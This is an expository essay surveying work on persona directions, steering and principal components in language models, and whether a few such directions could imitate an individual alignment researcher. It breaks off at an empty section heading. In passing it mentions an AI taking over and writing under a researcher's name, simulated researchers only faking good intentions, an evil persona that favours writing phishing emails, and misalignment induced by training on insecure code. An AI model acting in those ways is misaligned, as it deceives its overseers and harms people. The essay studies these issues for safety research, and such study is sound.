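# Can a few trait directions in a language model capture how an individual researcher thinks?

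## The question, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It is trained on text by a huge number of authors and can write in many voices, such as those of a hostile lawyer, a nurse, or a physicist who distrusts theory. Each voice corresponds to a pattern of numbers inside the model. Researchers can read and alter some of these patterns, and they have found that the characters a model can play differ mainly along a few directions in the space of these patterns. One of these directions, the Assistant Axis, runs from the average role-played character to the model's default assistant. Adding such a direction to the model's internal state changes how it writes.

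Separately, people who worry about the safety of advanced AI have proposed that models imitate human researchers, in some versions specific, named ones. Together, the two lines of work suggest that a handful of numbers might be enough to reproduce a given researcher's thinking. One would find where that researcher sits among the model's characters and use the numbers to move the model there.

### Proposals to imitate researchers

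Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, by the alignment researcher johnswentworth, gives the simplest case for having models imitate the people who do this work. The copies should do no worse than the researchers would have done, and they could run faster than real time. johnswentworth ranked this as the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas" and then listed its problems. Simulating a researcher at work in a stable environment is very different from training a model to predict what the researcher will publish. Nobody has written a johnswentworth post from 2050 yet, so a model asked for one has to extrapolate far beyond the writing it was trained on. If it extrapolates too far, it may predict that an AI has taken over by then and is writing under johnswentworth's name.

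*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) works out the prediction route in detail. It treats asking a model to predict another AI system as highly unsafe, because that system might itself be unsafe, and proposes having the model predict useful human work instead, with AI safety research as the main example. In one demonstration, GPT-3.5 received the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and wrote that no single solution exists. With only "ARC Technical Report" added before the title, to imply that the Alignment Research Center had written the document, the model produced something that at least looked like an attempt at a solution.

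A month later, the company Conjecture proposed a different target, human-like reasoning in general. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) called for systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", and Conjecture hoped that such systems would speed up alignment work. It expected that emotions, values and desires could largely be left out, which is nearly the reverse of copying somebody's personality. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* describes building these systems component by component, with language models that each handle a specific, predictable task.

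Some posts discuss imitating named people. *Project "MIRI as a Service"*, a post about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment group, proposes collecting everything a researcher has written, fine-tuning the best available model on it (continuing the model's training on those texts), and repeating this whenever a better model comes out. The discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post on handing safety research over to AI agents, covers "Eliezer sims", copies of the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. One participant did not know whether such copies could do the work, but thought it tractable to detect a copy that was only faking good intentions. Cohen and Hutter give a more general safety motive in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that even advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction.

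*Guardian Angels* (Gwern Branwen, 2026) proposes a "digital twin" for each knowledge worker, including researchers. This model would emulate one person's personality, values and preferences, and do far more work than that person could. Branwen would build it by continual training on the person's text, and plans to train a first prototype on about a gigabyte of his own.

Part of the original motive has weakened, though. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce failures such as deception while largely preserving a model's general ability. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the humans' methods, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.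 So where a failure already has a good measure, there seems to be little need to copy anybody. The case for imitation is stronger where no agreed score exists and people have to rely on someone's judgment about what is worth trying, but a copy is also hardest to check there.

### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token. This list is called an activation, and in current models it has thousands of entries. We can treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, along which the point can move.

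*Persona vectors* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, explains how to find a direction for a character trait. An automated procedure takes the trait's name and description and generates prompts that draw out opposite behaviours, such as flattering and non-flattering answers. The direction is the difference between the model's activations in the two kinds of response. Anthropic concentrated on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making things up), and also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

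Suppose, for a worked example, that an activation had only two numbers and the trait were scepticism. Two sceptical answers give the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), whose average is (5, 6). Two unsceptical answers give (1, 3) and (3, 1), whose average is (2, 2). The trait direction is the difference:

v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4)

Steering means adding a multiple of this direction to the model's activation h while it writes:

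h becomes h + a·v

If h is (1, 3) and the multiplier a is 0.5, the new activation is (1, 3) + (1.5, 2) = (2.5, 5). The later layers use this new activation, so the probabilities of the next word change. A larger a moves the activation farther, and a negative a moves it in the opposite direction. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change.

The same direction can also serve as a probe, which measures the trait without changing the activation. To compute the score, we multiply the matching entries of h and v, add the products and divide by the length of v, which is 5 here. The unsteered activation scores (1×3 + 3×4)/5 = 3, close to the unsceptical average of 2.8. The steered activation scores 5.5, slightly above the midpoint between the unsceptical average and the sceptical average of 7.8. Anthropic used its directions for both steering and probing. Adding the sycophancy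 direction made the model flatter the user, and scores along the "evil" direction tended to rise before the model began an evil response.

### Principal components and the Big Five

A trait direction is based on a trait that somebody has chosen, whereas principal components are computed from the data. Here the data are a model's average activations as it plays each of many characters, so each character is a single point. Persona space is the set of positions these points take. The first principal component is the direction along which the points spread most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones.

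Here are four invented characters, again in two dimensions, with positions measured from the centre of the cloud:

| Character | Position | Place along the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | (8, 6) | 10 |
| Clown | (−8, −6) | −10 |
| Nurse | (−3, 4) | 0 |
| Spy | (3, −4) | 0 |

The first component points along (4, 3), from the clown to the judge. Statisticians measure spread by squaring each point's distance from the centre and adding up the squares. The total here is 100 + 100 + 25 + 25 = 250, of which 200 lies along the first component, so that component's explained variance is 200/250, or 80 per cent.

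The first component alone describes the judge and the clown perfectly, but it doesn't distinguish the nurse from the spy. Explained variance is measured over the whole cloud, so it can be high even when the summary loses everything that separates two particular points.

Personality psychology made a similar reduction for people long before language models. Psychologists had large numbers of people rate themselves and others on many adjectives or short statements, and looked for ratings that rise and fall together. They repeatedly found five broad groups, now called the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism). A person's profile is a score on each. The scores describe general tendencies, so someone high in conscientiousness tends to be orderly and to finish things across situations. They don't measure what the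 person knows, so a chemist and a historian can have identical profiles.

Branwen comes close to the compression claim. He writes that human differences do not seem complex in the information-theoretic sense, and that major categories such as personality and moral values may need "perhaps kilobits" of information. That is small, but much more than a handful of directions would carry. Ten bits can place someone on a scale to about one part in a thousand, so five scales take fifty bits, and a kilobit is enough for a hundred. Branwen also mentions a hypothetical "Small Hundred" of finer personality traits.

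### What a way of thinking contains

Suppose a colleague shows a researcher a plan for detecting when a model is lying. The researcher answers in two curt sentences. She asks what the detector would show if it were only picking up the topic of conversation. She remembers a control condition that invalidated a similar result some years ago. She says that even a working detector would not be worth three months of work.

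The curtness is manner, which is how a person expresses thoughts, including tone, confidence, warmth and bluntness. Looking for a duller explanation first is a reasoning habit, a recurring move that is not tied to one subject. Checking, backtracking and trying small examples are also reasoning habits. The remembered control is part of her knowledge and methods, which also include the techniques she can carry out and the failures she has seen firsthand. The verdict about the three months is research taste, her judgment about which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. In practice these parts overlap, and her taste in detectors surely owes something to the result that failed, but a model could capture one of them and miss the others.

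*MirrorMind* (2025) describes a system that imitates individual scientists and divides what it models about each one among several stores. One holds the scientist's papers as retrievable passages, and another holds summaries of how the scientist's interests shifted over the years. A "persona schema" holds a network of the scientist's concepts, along with a description of their reasoning pattern and style. Manner and reasoning habits occupy a few entries in this schema, while knowledge takes up most of the rest of the system. Taste has no store of its own, although the concept network includes some methodological preferences. As an example of what an individual memory can contribute, *MirrorMind* gives Barbara McClintock's discovery of "jumping genes", which came out of decades of careful observation, often against mainstream opinion.

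*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores every research proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. The scores are the same for every researcher. The system represents each researcher's taste as a set of weights on the criteria and some conditional rules, which together turn the scores into a preference. Two researchers can therefore agree that a proposal is novel but narrow, and disagree about whether to pursue it.

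### Three claims and the argument to be tested

"A few directions capture how a researcher thinks" can mean at least three things, and they are far apart in strength.

The weakest version is that a few numbers can tell researchers apart. Five traits with ten distinguishable levels each allow 100,000 different profiles, enough in principle to give everyone in a sizeable field a separate one. Like staff numbers, these profiles could identify researchers without describing how they think. Fan and colleagues offer some evidence for a more interesting version, in which the numbers also reflect preferences, though their numbers are not directions in a model's activations. Their method used 15 comparisons per researcher and found sharply different tastes among specialists in quantum algorithms, including opposite choices between the same two proposals. Fixed weights alone missed some of these conflicts,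 but the conditional rules recovered them.

A stronger claim is that a steered model resembles a given researcher, so that people who know her would recognise her in its output. Much of the commercial talk about personalised models involves claims at least this strong. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) questions whether such a model can be anyone's twin.

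The strongest claim is that a steered model reaches the researcher's own judgments on problems she has not yet written about. The relevant measure is individual fidelity, which is how well the model's predictions match the ways her answers differ from the average answer. Raw agreement is a poor test because, if her colleagues would give the same answer as she does to eight questions in ten, a model that always gives the field's usual answer scores 80 per cent without capturing anything specific to her. A comment on *Project “MIRI as a Service”* suggests a practical start: put the same questions to the copy and the researcher, compare their answers, and have the researcher rate the copy as a substitute.

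The safety proposals that rely on named researchers need this strongest claim to be true. Conjecture set a comparable standard even for human-like systems that aren't modeled on a named person. It said that one should be able to replace the humans in any scheme with emulations without drastically changing how the scheme behaves.

The argument that a handful of directions could meet such a standard has three premises:

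1. Persona space has few dimensions.
2. A researcher's way of thinking is a position in persona space.
3. Steering a model to that position reproduces the researcher's judgments.

If all of them hold, a short list of numbers is enough. With k trait directions v₁ to vₖ, the researcher is the list of multipliers a₁ to aₖ, and the model that thinks like her is the ordinary model with its activation h changed to

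h + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

None of the proposals above contains the argument in quite this form, and those that aim at particular people mostly rely on fine-tuning or on stores of the person's writing. But getting from measurements of persona space to a copy of a researcher requires this argument. Its premises need different kinds of evidence. Finding how many dimensions persona space has requires measuring activations. Whether a real person's thinking is a position in that space depends on how people differ from one another, and on how much of expert judgment is general tendency and how much is knowledge of the particular case. Testing the premise about steering requires experiments that change a model's activations and then compare its answers with the researcher's.

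## What it means to say that persona space is low-dimensional

The first premise, that persona space has few dimensions, depends mostly on one experiment. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters that three openly available models can play: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B (the final number is the model's size in billions of weights). How much their result implies about individual people depends on what they counted.

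### Mapping 275 characters

Lu and colleagues first listed 275 roles with the help of another language model. Some were human, such as gamer and consultant, and others were non-human, such as ghost and hive. For each role, the helper model wrote five system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation, telling the target model to be that character. They also used 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. The target model answered every question under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role.

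A separate model then judged whether each answer was in character. In some answers the target model fully adopted the role, while in others it still described itself as an AI but took on some of the role's attributes. Lu and colleagues treated these as separate characters, so one role could produce both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot". They discarded answers that ignored the role and required at least ten usable answers for each character. This left 377 to 463 characters, depending on the target model.

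For each answer, they averaged the activations at a middle layer over all its tokens. They then averaged over each character's answers to get one point per character. Finally, they subtracted the mean of these points and computed the principal components.

Four components account for 70 per cent of the variance between characters in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These numbers are small. If the characters had varied equally along all 448 of Gemma's components, it would have taken more than 300 to reach 70 per cent.

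Those 4, 8 or 19 components explain 70 per cent of the variance but locate a character only roughly. Variance is measured in squared distances, so leaving out 30 per cent of it puts a typical character's estimated position off by about 55 per cent of its distance from the centre of the cloud (√0.30 ≈ 0.55).

Averaging a character's many answers into one point also removes the differences between them. A character who distrusts statistical arguments but readily believes anecdotes would have an average showing moderate scepticism, much like that of a character who is mildly sceptical about everything. A single point in persona space can therefore represent a general tendency, but not the pattern of exceptions to it.

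### Where researchers fall

The first component has fantastical characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. It is very similar in all three models, and the roles' positions along it correlate above 0.92 between any two of them. The default assistant lies near one end, within 3 per cent of the range from the most extreme role. On each of the next nine components, it lies somewhere in the middle.

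The "researcher" role is close to the assistant's end. In Gemma, it is one of the five roles that align best with that end, along with engineer, analyst, examiner and forecaster. For a later test, Lu and colleagues picked the 50 roles that ranked closest to the assistant on average across the three models, including researcher, debugger and lawyer. The models typically took on such roles while still introducing themselves as an AI, so a model's generic researcher persona is roughly the same as its assistant persona.

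So the largest axis of persona space separates researchers from bards and ghosts, but probably doesn't separate researchers much from one another. This is an inference, since the study had one researcher role and no individual researchers. A flamboyant physicist might land a little farther from the assistant than a dry one, but both would presumably fall among the engineers and analysts, within a small part of the axis.

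The later components look more useful for telling scholars apart, because two colleagues could differ along them. Gemma's second component has theorists and perfectionists at one end, and chefs and bartenders at the other. Its third runs from archaeologists, philosophers and naturalists to teachers and tutors, a contrast Lu and colleagues tentatively read as solitary versus relational. Llama's third component has mathematicians and robots at one end, and idealists and evangelists at the other.

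These components vary from model to model. The second component in Qwen and Llama runs from collective beings, such as swarms and hives, to individuals, such as teenagers and amateurs, and has much less in common with Gemma's. The third components of Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and both are nearly unrelated to Gemma's, so a researcher's coordinate on the third component would mean different things in Gemma and Llama. Lu and colleagues interpreted the components mainly from the roles at each end, and they say a more rigorous interpretation would require steering experiments and quantitative tests.

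They also repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles. Even fewer components explained 70 per cent of the variance, 4 in Gemma and Qwen and 7 in Llama. The first component ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from analytical to intuitive and the third from accessible to erudite. These two are closer to describing how a person thinks than the role component that measures distance from a ghost.

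Lu and colleagues also measured the activations of 18,777 assistant responses from a collection of real chats. Between 19.4 and 33.6 per cent of the variance lay along the persona components, depending on the model. The rest probably reflects the responses' subject matter and sentence structure.

Persona space accounts for a third or less of the variation in a model's activations, so fixing the model's position in that space leaves most of the variation undetermined. The rest presumably includes the model's representation of the problem it is working on, and a researcher's judgment about that problem has to depend on that representation. Persona may still account for more than a third of what the model does, because a small movement in the activations can have a large effect on the output.

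### Two components for 385 traits

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller count, based on how traits relate to one another. The study began with an online quiz in which about 3.4 million volunteers had rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Filtering left 385 scales that could also be measured inside a model, Qwen 2.5-7B.

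They built a direction for each scale much as Anthropic built its persona vectors. The model described what it would do in ten everyday scenarios, playing characters from one end of the scale and then from the other. One prompt, for instance, had it play Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, who is known for being cunning.

The first two principal components of these 385 directions explained 59 per cent of their variance, 37 per cent from the first and 22 per cent from the second. Scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy and precise–vague dominated the first, and warm–cold and kind–cruel dominated the second. Geng and colleagues interpreted the two components as competence and warmth, dimensions that psychologists in the 1960s had found in people's impressions of one another.

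The comparison between the model and the volunteers uses two tables. Each entry in the human table is the correlation between two scales across the characters, so it is high if characters whom people rate as brave also tend to be rated as loyal. The corresponding entry in the model's table is the correlation between the model's directions for the same two scales. Over the 73,920 pairs of scales, the two tables correlated at r = 0.77. The correlation was still 0.71 after removing near-synonymous pairs, and 0.61 after removing the model's whole first component from every direction.

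This is good evidence that the model has learned which traits people expect to go together. It is weaker evidence about how many numbers are needed to describe a person, because each point in this cloud is a trait rather than a person. Two components can organise a vocabulary of traits without describing any individual precisely. The larger component would also be poor at distinguishing between the people a safety group would want to copy, because they are presumably all knowledgeable, diligent and precise.

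Geng and colleagues tested their method on 256 fictional characters who had not been used to build the directions. They fed the model each character's lines and compared the resulting trait profiles with the volunteers' ratings. The median correlation across all 385 scales was 0.33. The method did worst on characters whose speech doesn't match their personality. Denny Crane, a television lawyer, speaks with great confidence, and the method scored him as focused and precise, but the volunteers rated him as the absent-minded lawyer in decline that he is. Geng and colleagues concluded that the method picks up the personality a character presents in speech. For a researcher, that would largely be her manner, so a timid thinker who writes bold papers could be scored as bold.

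The study used one fairly small model and didn't test whether the model uses this structure when it writes.

### Two thousand personas on a curved surface

The cloud in *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) comes closest to representing individuals. It covers about 2,000 personas, 1,500 from a synthetic collection spanning professions, demographics and values, and 500 based on literary characters. A typical description is "a conflict-averse pediatrician who prioritizes harmony". Three models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, answered 40 questions about concrete situations as each persona. Xu and colleagues took the activation at the last token of each answer, subtracted the activation of the same model without a persona, and averaged over the questions.

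They needed between 200 and 500 principal components to keep 99 per cent of the cloud's variance. But the cloud's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it, was between 15 and 23.

A bead on a spiral spring shows how both can be true. The bead's distance along the wire is enough to give its position, so the wire has an intrinsic dimension of one. But the wire coils through three-dimensional space, so describing it takes three principal components, which are straight. Xu and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension with two methods. One uses distances to neighbouring points. Among points scattered evenly on a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a surface it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2 to the power d. The other method counts the directions in each neighbourhood that have more variance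 than noise would produce. The two estimates agreed to within two dimensions.

The difference between the two numbers matters for the argument about researchers because the formula for a steered model adds up multiples of fixed, straight directions. The smaller count, 15 to 23, refers to coordinates along a curved surface, which point in different directions in different places. A straight line from one coil of the spring to the next leaves the wire. Placing a persona accurately using only fixed directions therefore requires a number of directions closer to the larger count.

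It is hard to tell how much nearer, because some of the 200 to 500 components may be noise. An average over one token from each of forty answers is much less stable than an average over hundreds of complete answers, which many of the points in the Assistant Axis study use. Such instability scatters the points in many directions and adds components unrelated to persona.

### Why the counts differ

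| Study | What one point stands for | What the count means | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | A role | Components for 70% of variance | 4, 8 or 19 |
| Lu and colleagues | A trait | Components for 70% of variance | 4, 4 or 7 |
| Geng and colleagues | A trait scale | Components for 59% of variance | 2 |
| Geng and colleagues | A trait scale | Components for 90% of variance | 21 |
| Xu and colleagues | A described persona | Components for 99% of variance | 200–500 |
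| Xu and colleagues | A described persona | Intrinsic dimension | 15–23 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of threshold, since two components and 21 components describe the same 385 trait directions. By the square-root rule above, a summary that explains 59 per cent of the variance misses a typical point by 64 per cent of its distance from the centre. The error is 32 per cent when the summary explains 90 per cent of the variance, and 10 per cent when it explains 99 per cent. The acceptable error depends on the use. Telling a judge from a clown takes little precision, but two members of the same research group may be so close together that even a small error could be larger than the distance between them.

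Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by using the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio equals k when k components share the variance equally and the others have none. For Geng and colleagues' directions, it is 5.16, a third answer from the same data. But the ratio gives little weight to components with small variance, so we can't use it to judge whether those components matter.

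The number of components also depends on the model. Llama needed almost five times as many as Gemma for the same list of roles. Llama was the largest of the three models, but a comparison of three models from different families can't show whether size is the reason. None of the three was among the strongest models at the time. Lu and colleagues also excluded reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

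Further training can change the number of dimensions within a single model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the participation ratio for 1,000 personas in Qwen3-235B before and after training on insecure code, which tends to make models behave badly in general. The ratio fell by 10.5 per cent at the last layer. The number of dimensions therefore depends on the model, its training and the personas it is asked to play.

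### The main axes depend on who is in the sample

The influence of the persona list is clearest in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation* (Malik and ElSherief, 2026), which used six kinds of assistant: one that uses emoji, one that writes only in capitals, one that replies in Chinese, one that answers as an Indian assistant would, one that refuses to answer and one that is frustrated. The first principal component of these six ran from refusing to being frustrated, the second from the Chinese assistant to the Indian one, and the third from emoji to capitals.

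None of this resembles an axis from ghosts to consultants, or axes of competence and warmth. Yet one of Malik and ElSherief's two models was Qwen 2.5-7B, in which Geng and colleagues found competence and warmth. The layers and methods differed, but the obvious explanation is that the samples differed too. Principal components describe the largest differences among the points supplied, so if half of the points differ in language or typography, the components will reflect that.

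A short list of personas also limits how many dimensions a study can find. Six points, measured from their own centre, can have at most five components. Similarly, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which uses eight personas to study how models reason, found that their directions had an effective rank (another way to count the dimensions that a set of vectors fills) between 1.85 and 3.74. This shows some overlap among the eight, but it is very weak evidence of how many dimensions a thousand personas would fill.

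Malik and ElSherief also used a different method to measure how many directions a single persona takes up. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a prompt contained the persona's instruction. They then removed the direction the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until no simple classifier could do better than guessing. This took 18 to 23 rounds in Llama 3 8B and 26 to 36 in Qwen. Even the instruction to use emoji left traces along 22 directions in Llama, more than were needed to reach the 70 per cent mark for Gemma's whole role space.

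The comparison makes the result look bigger than it is, because one direction alone produced an average of 9.5 emoji per response and adding the others raised it only to 13.5. Most of the 22 directions are therefore minor or redundant in their effect on visible behaviour. But the result does distinguish two numbers that are easy to confuse: how many directions account for the main differences between characters, and how many show some trace of a single character.

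*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) calls the leading components of role space "exploratory readouts" and warns against treating them as natural categories of persona. That seems right, though the Assistant Axis is more likely than most to be more than an effect of the list of roles, because it appeared in three models and can also be obtained directly by subtracting the average role from the default assistant. The components after it have no such support. None of these studies sampled researchers, whose largest differences might lie along directions that nobody has looked at yet.

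### Explained variance and telling individuals apart

A low-dimensional map of characters could fail to distinguish two researchers even if it were perfectly stable, just as one component failed to separate the nurse from the spy. For example, four invented people might be measured along two axes, one that separates the types and another that separates the members of a type.

| Person | Type axis | Individual axis |
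|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 3 | 1 |
| Researcher B | 3 | −1 |
| Poet A | −3 | 1 |
| Poet B | −3 | −1 |

The variance, or average squared distance from the centre, is 9 along the type axis and 1 along the individual axis. The type axis is therefore the first principal component and explains 90 per cent of the total variance. The participation ratio is (9 + 1)²/(9² + 1²), or about 1.2. Both researchers are at 3 on the type axis, so it explains none of the variance between them, even though one number per person looks almost sufficient by either measure.

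Replacing each type with its average reduces the four people to two points, (3, 0) and (−3, 0). This is roughly what happens when a study has a single role called "researcher". One component now explains 100 per cent of the variance. Averaging has removed the individual axis from the data, and no later analysis of those two points could recover it.

Suppose instead that the sample contains only the same two researchers. They differ only on the individual axis, so that axis becomes the first component and the type axis explains none of the variance.

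The example assumes that researchers differ from each other along directions orthogonal to the one that separates researchers from poets. This may not be true of real activations. If the direction that separates accountants from artists also separates more analytical researchers from more intuitive ones, then a leading component would capture part of what distinguishes one researcher from another. So far, the evidence on how much it would capture is indirect.

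*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) examined the activations that models produce for scientific abstracts. The components with the most variance carried broad facts, such as that a passage is about physics. Components with less variance seemed to carry finer distinctions, such as condensed matter versus particle physics, but the evidence for these is suggestive at best because it came from inspecting examples by hand. Research in the early 1990s found a similar split in photographs of faces. The components with the most variance were best for identifying a face's sex, and those with less variance were better for telling known faces from unknown ones.

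Xu and colleagues tested more directly whether personas that are near each other in activation space also behave alike. They asked each persona 150 questions about topics such as morality, risk and decision-making, and measured how similar the answers were. From these measurements they built 10,000 triplets, each with one persona, a second that behaves like it and a third that doesn't. They then checked whether the second persona was closer to the first in activation space than the third was.

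Straight-line distance was right on about 61 per cent of the triplets, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Distance along the curved surface was right on about 67 per cent. On the multiple-choice questions alone, where similar wording can't help, the figures were about 60 and 64 per cent.

These are modest scores on an easy version of the task. The similar persona came from the 5 per cent closest in behaviour, while the dissimilar one came from the farthest 20 per cent and was at least three times as far away. Two researchers in the same field would usually differ much less than that. Professional personas such as teachers, doctors and engineers also formed dense clusters in the activations, while fictional characters were more isolated.

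Part of the improvement from 61 to 67 per cent came before Xu and colleagues used any curvature. They first rescaled the space so that a step along a direction with little variance counted as a longer step. This alone raised the score by 2 to 2.5 points, and for the professional personas it accounted for most of the gain over straight-line distance. So the directions with little variance carried some information about behaviour, which the directions with more variance had obscured. This bears on the toy example, because it is what one would expect if members of a profession differ mainly in ways that contribute little to the total spread.

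However, the gain is small, and distance adds up differences along all directions, whether or not they matter for the question. A probe trained to predict one kind of judgment might extract much more information from the same activations. The triplets show that closeness in persona space is a poor guide to similar behaviour in small models, but the activations may still contain the information needed to predict that behaviour.

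### A few numbers that select a great deal

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) give the most favourable reading of low dimensionality in *Where is the Mind?*, which asks which parts of a language model, if any, could count as minds. To answer this, they need characters that one can recognise across conversations. If characters varied along as many dimensions as the activations have, there would be no concise structure, and a single dimension would be too few to separate characters that plainly differ. The number of dimensions counted by Lu and colleagues falls between these extremes. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the seemingly endless catalogue of characters is "surface variation on a handful of dimensions".

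Beckmann and Butlin want to separate the helpful assistant from characters with very different values. Explained variance is a reasonable guide to differences that large, so the toy example does little to weaken this use of the result.

They also view persona directions as gateways, an idea that could support the compression claim. A model's weights contain a large repertoire of possible lines of inference, some of which contradict one another, and the position along a few directions determines which of them are active. If that is correct, a character's coordinates only need to select its beliefs and judgments, not contain them, so a few coordinates could be enough.

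Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment by Gilg and colleagues as evidence that the selection affects more than tone. The experiment found a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. With the default assistant, activity along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. With an evil persona, it was high for phishing. Changing the persona therefore changed what the model favoured as well as how it expressed itself. This is probably the best reply to the view that persona space can only capture style.

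A few coordinates can select a persona only if the model has already learned what it needs to produce that persona. Villains are common in the text that models learn from, so a model can presumably produce a coherent one. For a particular researcher, the model would need to have learned the reasoning that leads to her judgments, and a handful of coordinates would have to distinguish it from the reasoning that leads to her colleagues' judgments. The gateway idea makes this conceivable, but it gives no reason to expect it for any given person.

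Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space promising but limited, since at the time it came from one study of 275 roles in fairly small models. They distinguish personas, which are stable profiles that a model tends to settle into, from roles, which it can play on request. They see partial evidence for at least three personas: the assistant, an evil character and one that claims to be conscious.

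They say there is no Charles Darwin persona, although a model can play Darwin as a shallower profile on top of the deeper one. They cite Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that a model's internal representation of what is true stayed largely intact when it convincingly performed historical figures. Darwin left books, notebooks and thousands of letters, and generations of scholars have written about how he thought. If all that text doesn't give him a stable place of his own in persona space, a living alignment researcher with a few dozen papers and posts is unlikely to have one.

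## Directions for the Big Five and for thinking styles

Even if a researcher has no place in persona space, it might still be possible to represent her by combining traits that the model does represent, such as high openness, low warmth and strong scepticism. The formula for a steered model describes such a combination. This approach requires trait directions to change traits reliably, even when several are applied at once, and the traits to affect what the model concludes as well as how it sounds.

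Anthropic tested its persona vectors on two small models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The procedure starts from a description of the trait, so it could in principle produce a direction for a thinking style such as "looks for the dullest explanation first".

But steering can also make a model less capable. When training had given a model a bad trait, subtracting the trait's direction while the model wrote reduced the trait but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Anthropic avoided most of this loss by adding the direction during training instead, so that training no longer had to push the model towards the trait. The loss therefore seems to come from disturbing the activations while the model is writing, as the formula for a steered researcher does.

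### Reading and steering the Big Five

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for directions in Llama 3.3 70B that match the Big Five. They had the model answer a standard 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, giving a rating and a short explanation for every item. The model disagreed with "I feel little concern for others" as the gangster Tony Soprano, citing loyalty to family and friends, and strongly agreed as the media tycoon Logan Roy. The ratings gave each character a score on all five traits, and the explanations served as a description of the character.

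Frising and Balcells then put these descriptions into prompts with ten ordinary questions and recorded the model's activations. Some questions left room for personality, such as one about a difficult decision, and others left almost none, such as "What are the primary colors?" For each trait they fitted the equation

s = w·a + b

Here s is the trait score, a is the activation and b is a constant. The fit finds the direction w that best predicts the scores. This direction reflects the whole range of scores, whereas a persona vector comes only from comparing answers that show the trait with answers that don't.

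Before fitting the regression, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait to "average out individual differences" and get a picture of the typical person with that score. This made the regression more stable and gave the same directions across prompts.

This is a sensible way to find a direction for extraversion, but like a single "researcher" role, it averages away differences between individuals. Each trait has ten items with five possible ratings, so there are at most 41 different totals, and averaging characters with the same total reduces the 406 characters to at most 41 points. For example, two characters could both score 30 for extraversion when one happily starts conversations but hates being the centre of attention, and the other loves attention but is quiet around strangers, and their average would show neither pattern.

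Skipping the averaging wouldn't help much, because the information is lost when a trait score replaces the person's answers. The regression would still be predicting that score, so any difference between two people with the same score would count as noise in the regression. Frising and Balcells raise a related worry, that a model may not clearly represent an "average personality". They also cite the psychologist William Revelle and colleagues, who use the word "persome", by analogy with the genome, for the finer structure beneath the traits. On that view, people with similar traits can answer individual items very differently.

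The trait directions worked well as probes, cleanly separating adjectives that psychologists associate with the high end of each trait from those associated with the low end, especially in the middle and later layers. The directions along which the activations varied most were a poor guide to personality in this model. They were nearly at right angles to the trait directions at the last token of the prompt, and they didn't steer the model reliably.

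The results for steering were more mixed. In a forced-choice test, the model had to pick the five statements that fitted it best from ten, five typical of extraverts and five typical of introverts. Raising the multiplier on the most reliable direction moved its choices consistently from introverted to extraverted statements, though in jumps. Five of the ten statements were new, so the direction had captured more than the original questionnaire. But the test covered only extraversion, and multipliers above 0.4 or below -0.4 produced gibberish.

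When Frising and Balcells added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering no longer had a visible effect, and the model chose extraverted statements whatever the multiplier. They also saw little change in open-ended writing, such as a reply to an unhappy customer, though they inspected these answers by eye and didn't score them.

This weakness may be partly because they added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, whereas it is more common to keep adding it as the model writes. Still, the effect of the description matters for imitating a researcher, because any serious attempt would put a lot of text into the prompt, including the problem, the relevant results and probably some of her own writing. If such text usually outweighs the direction, the direction would add little to the imitation.

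### Directions for Jungian thinking styles

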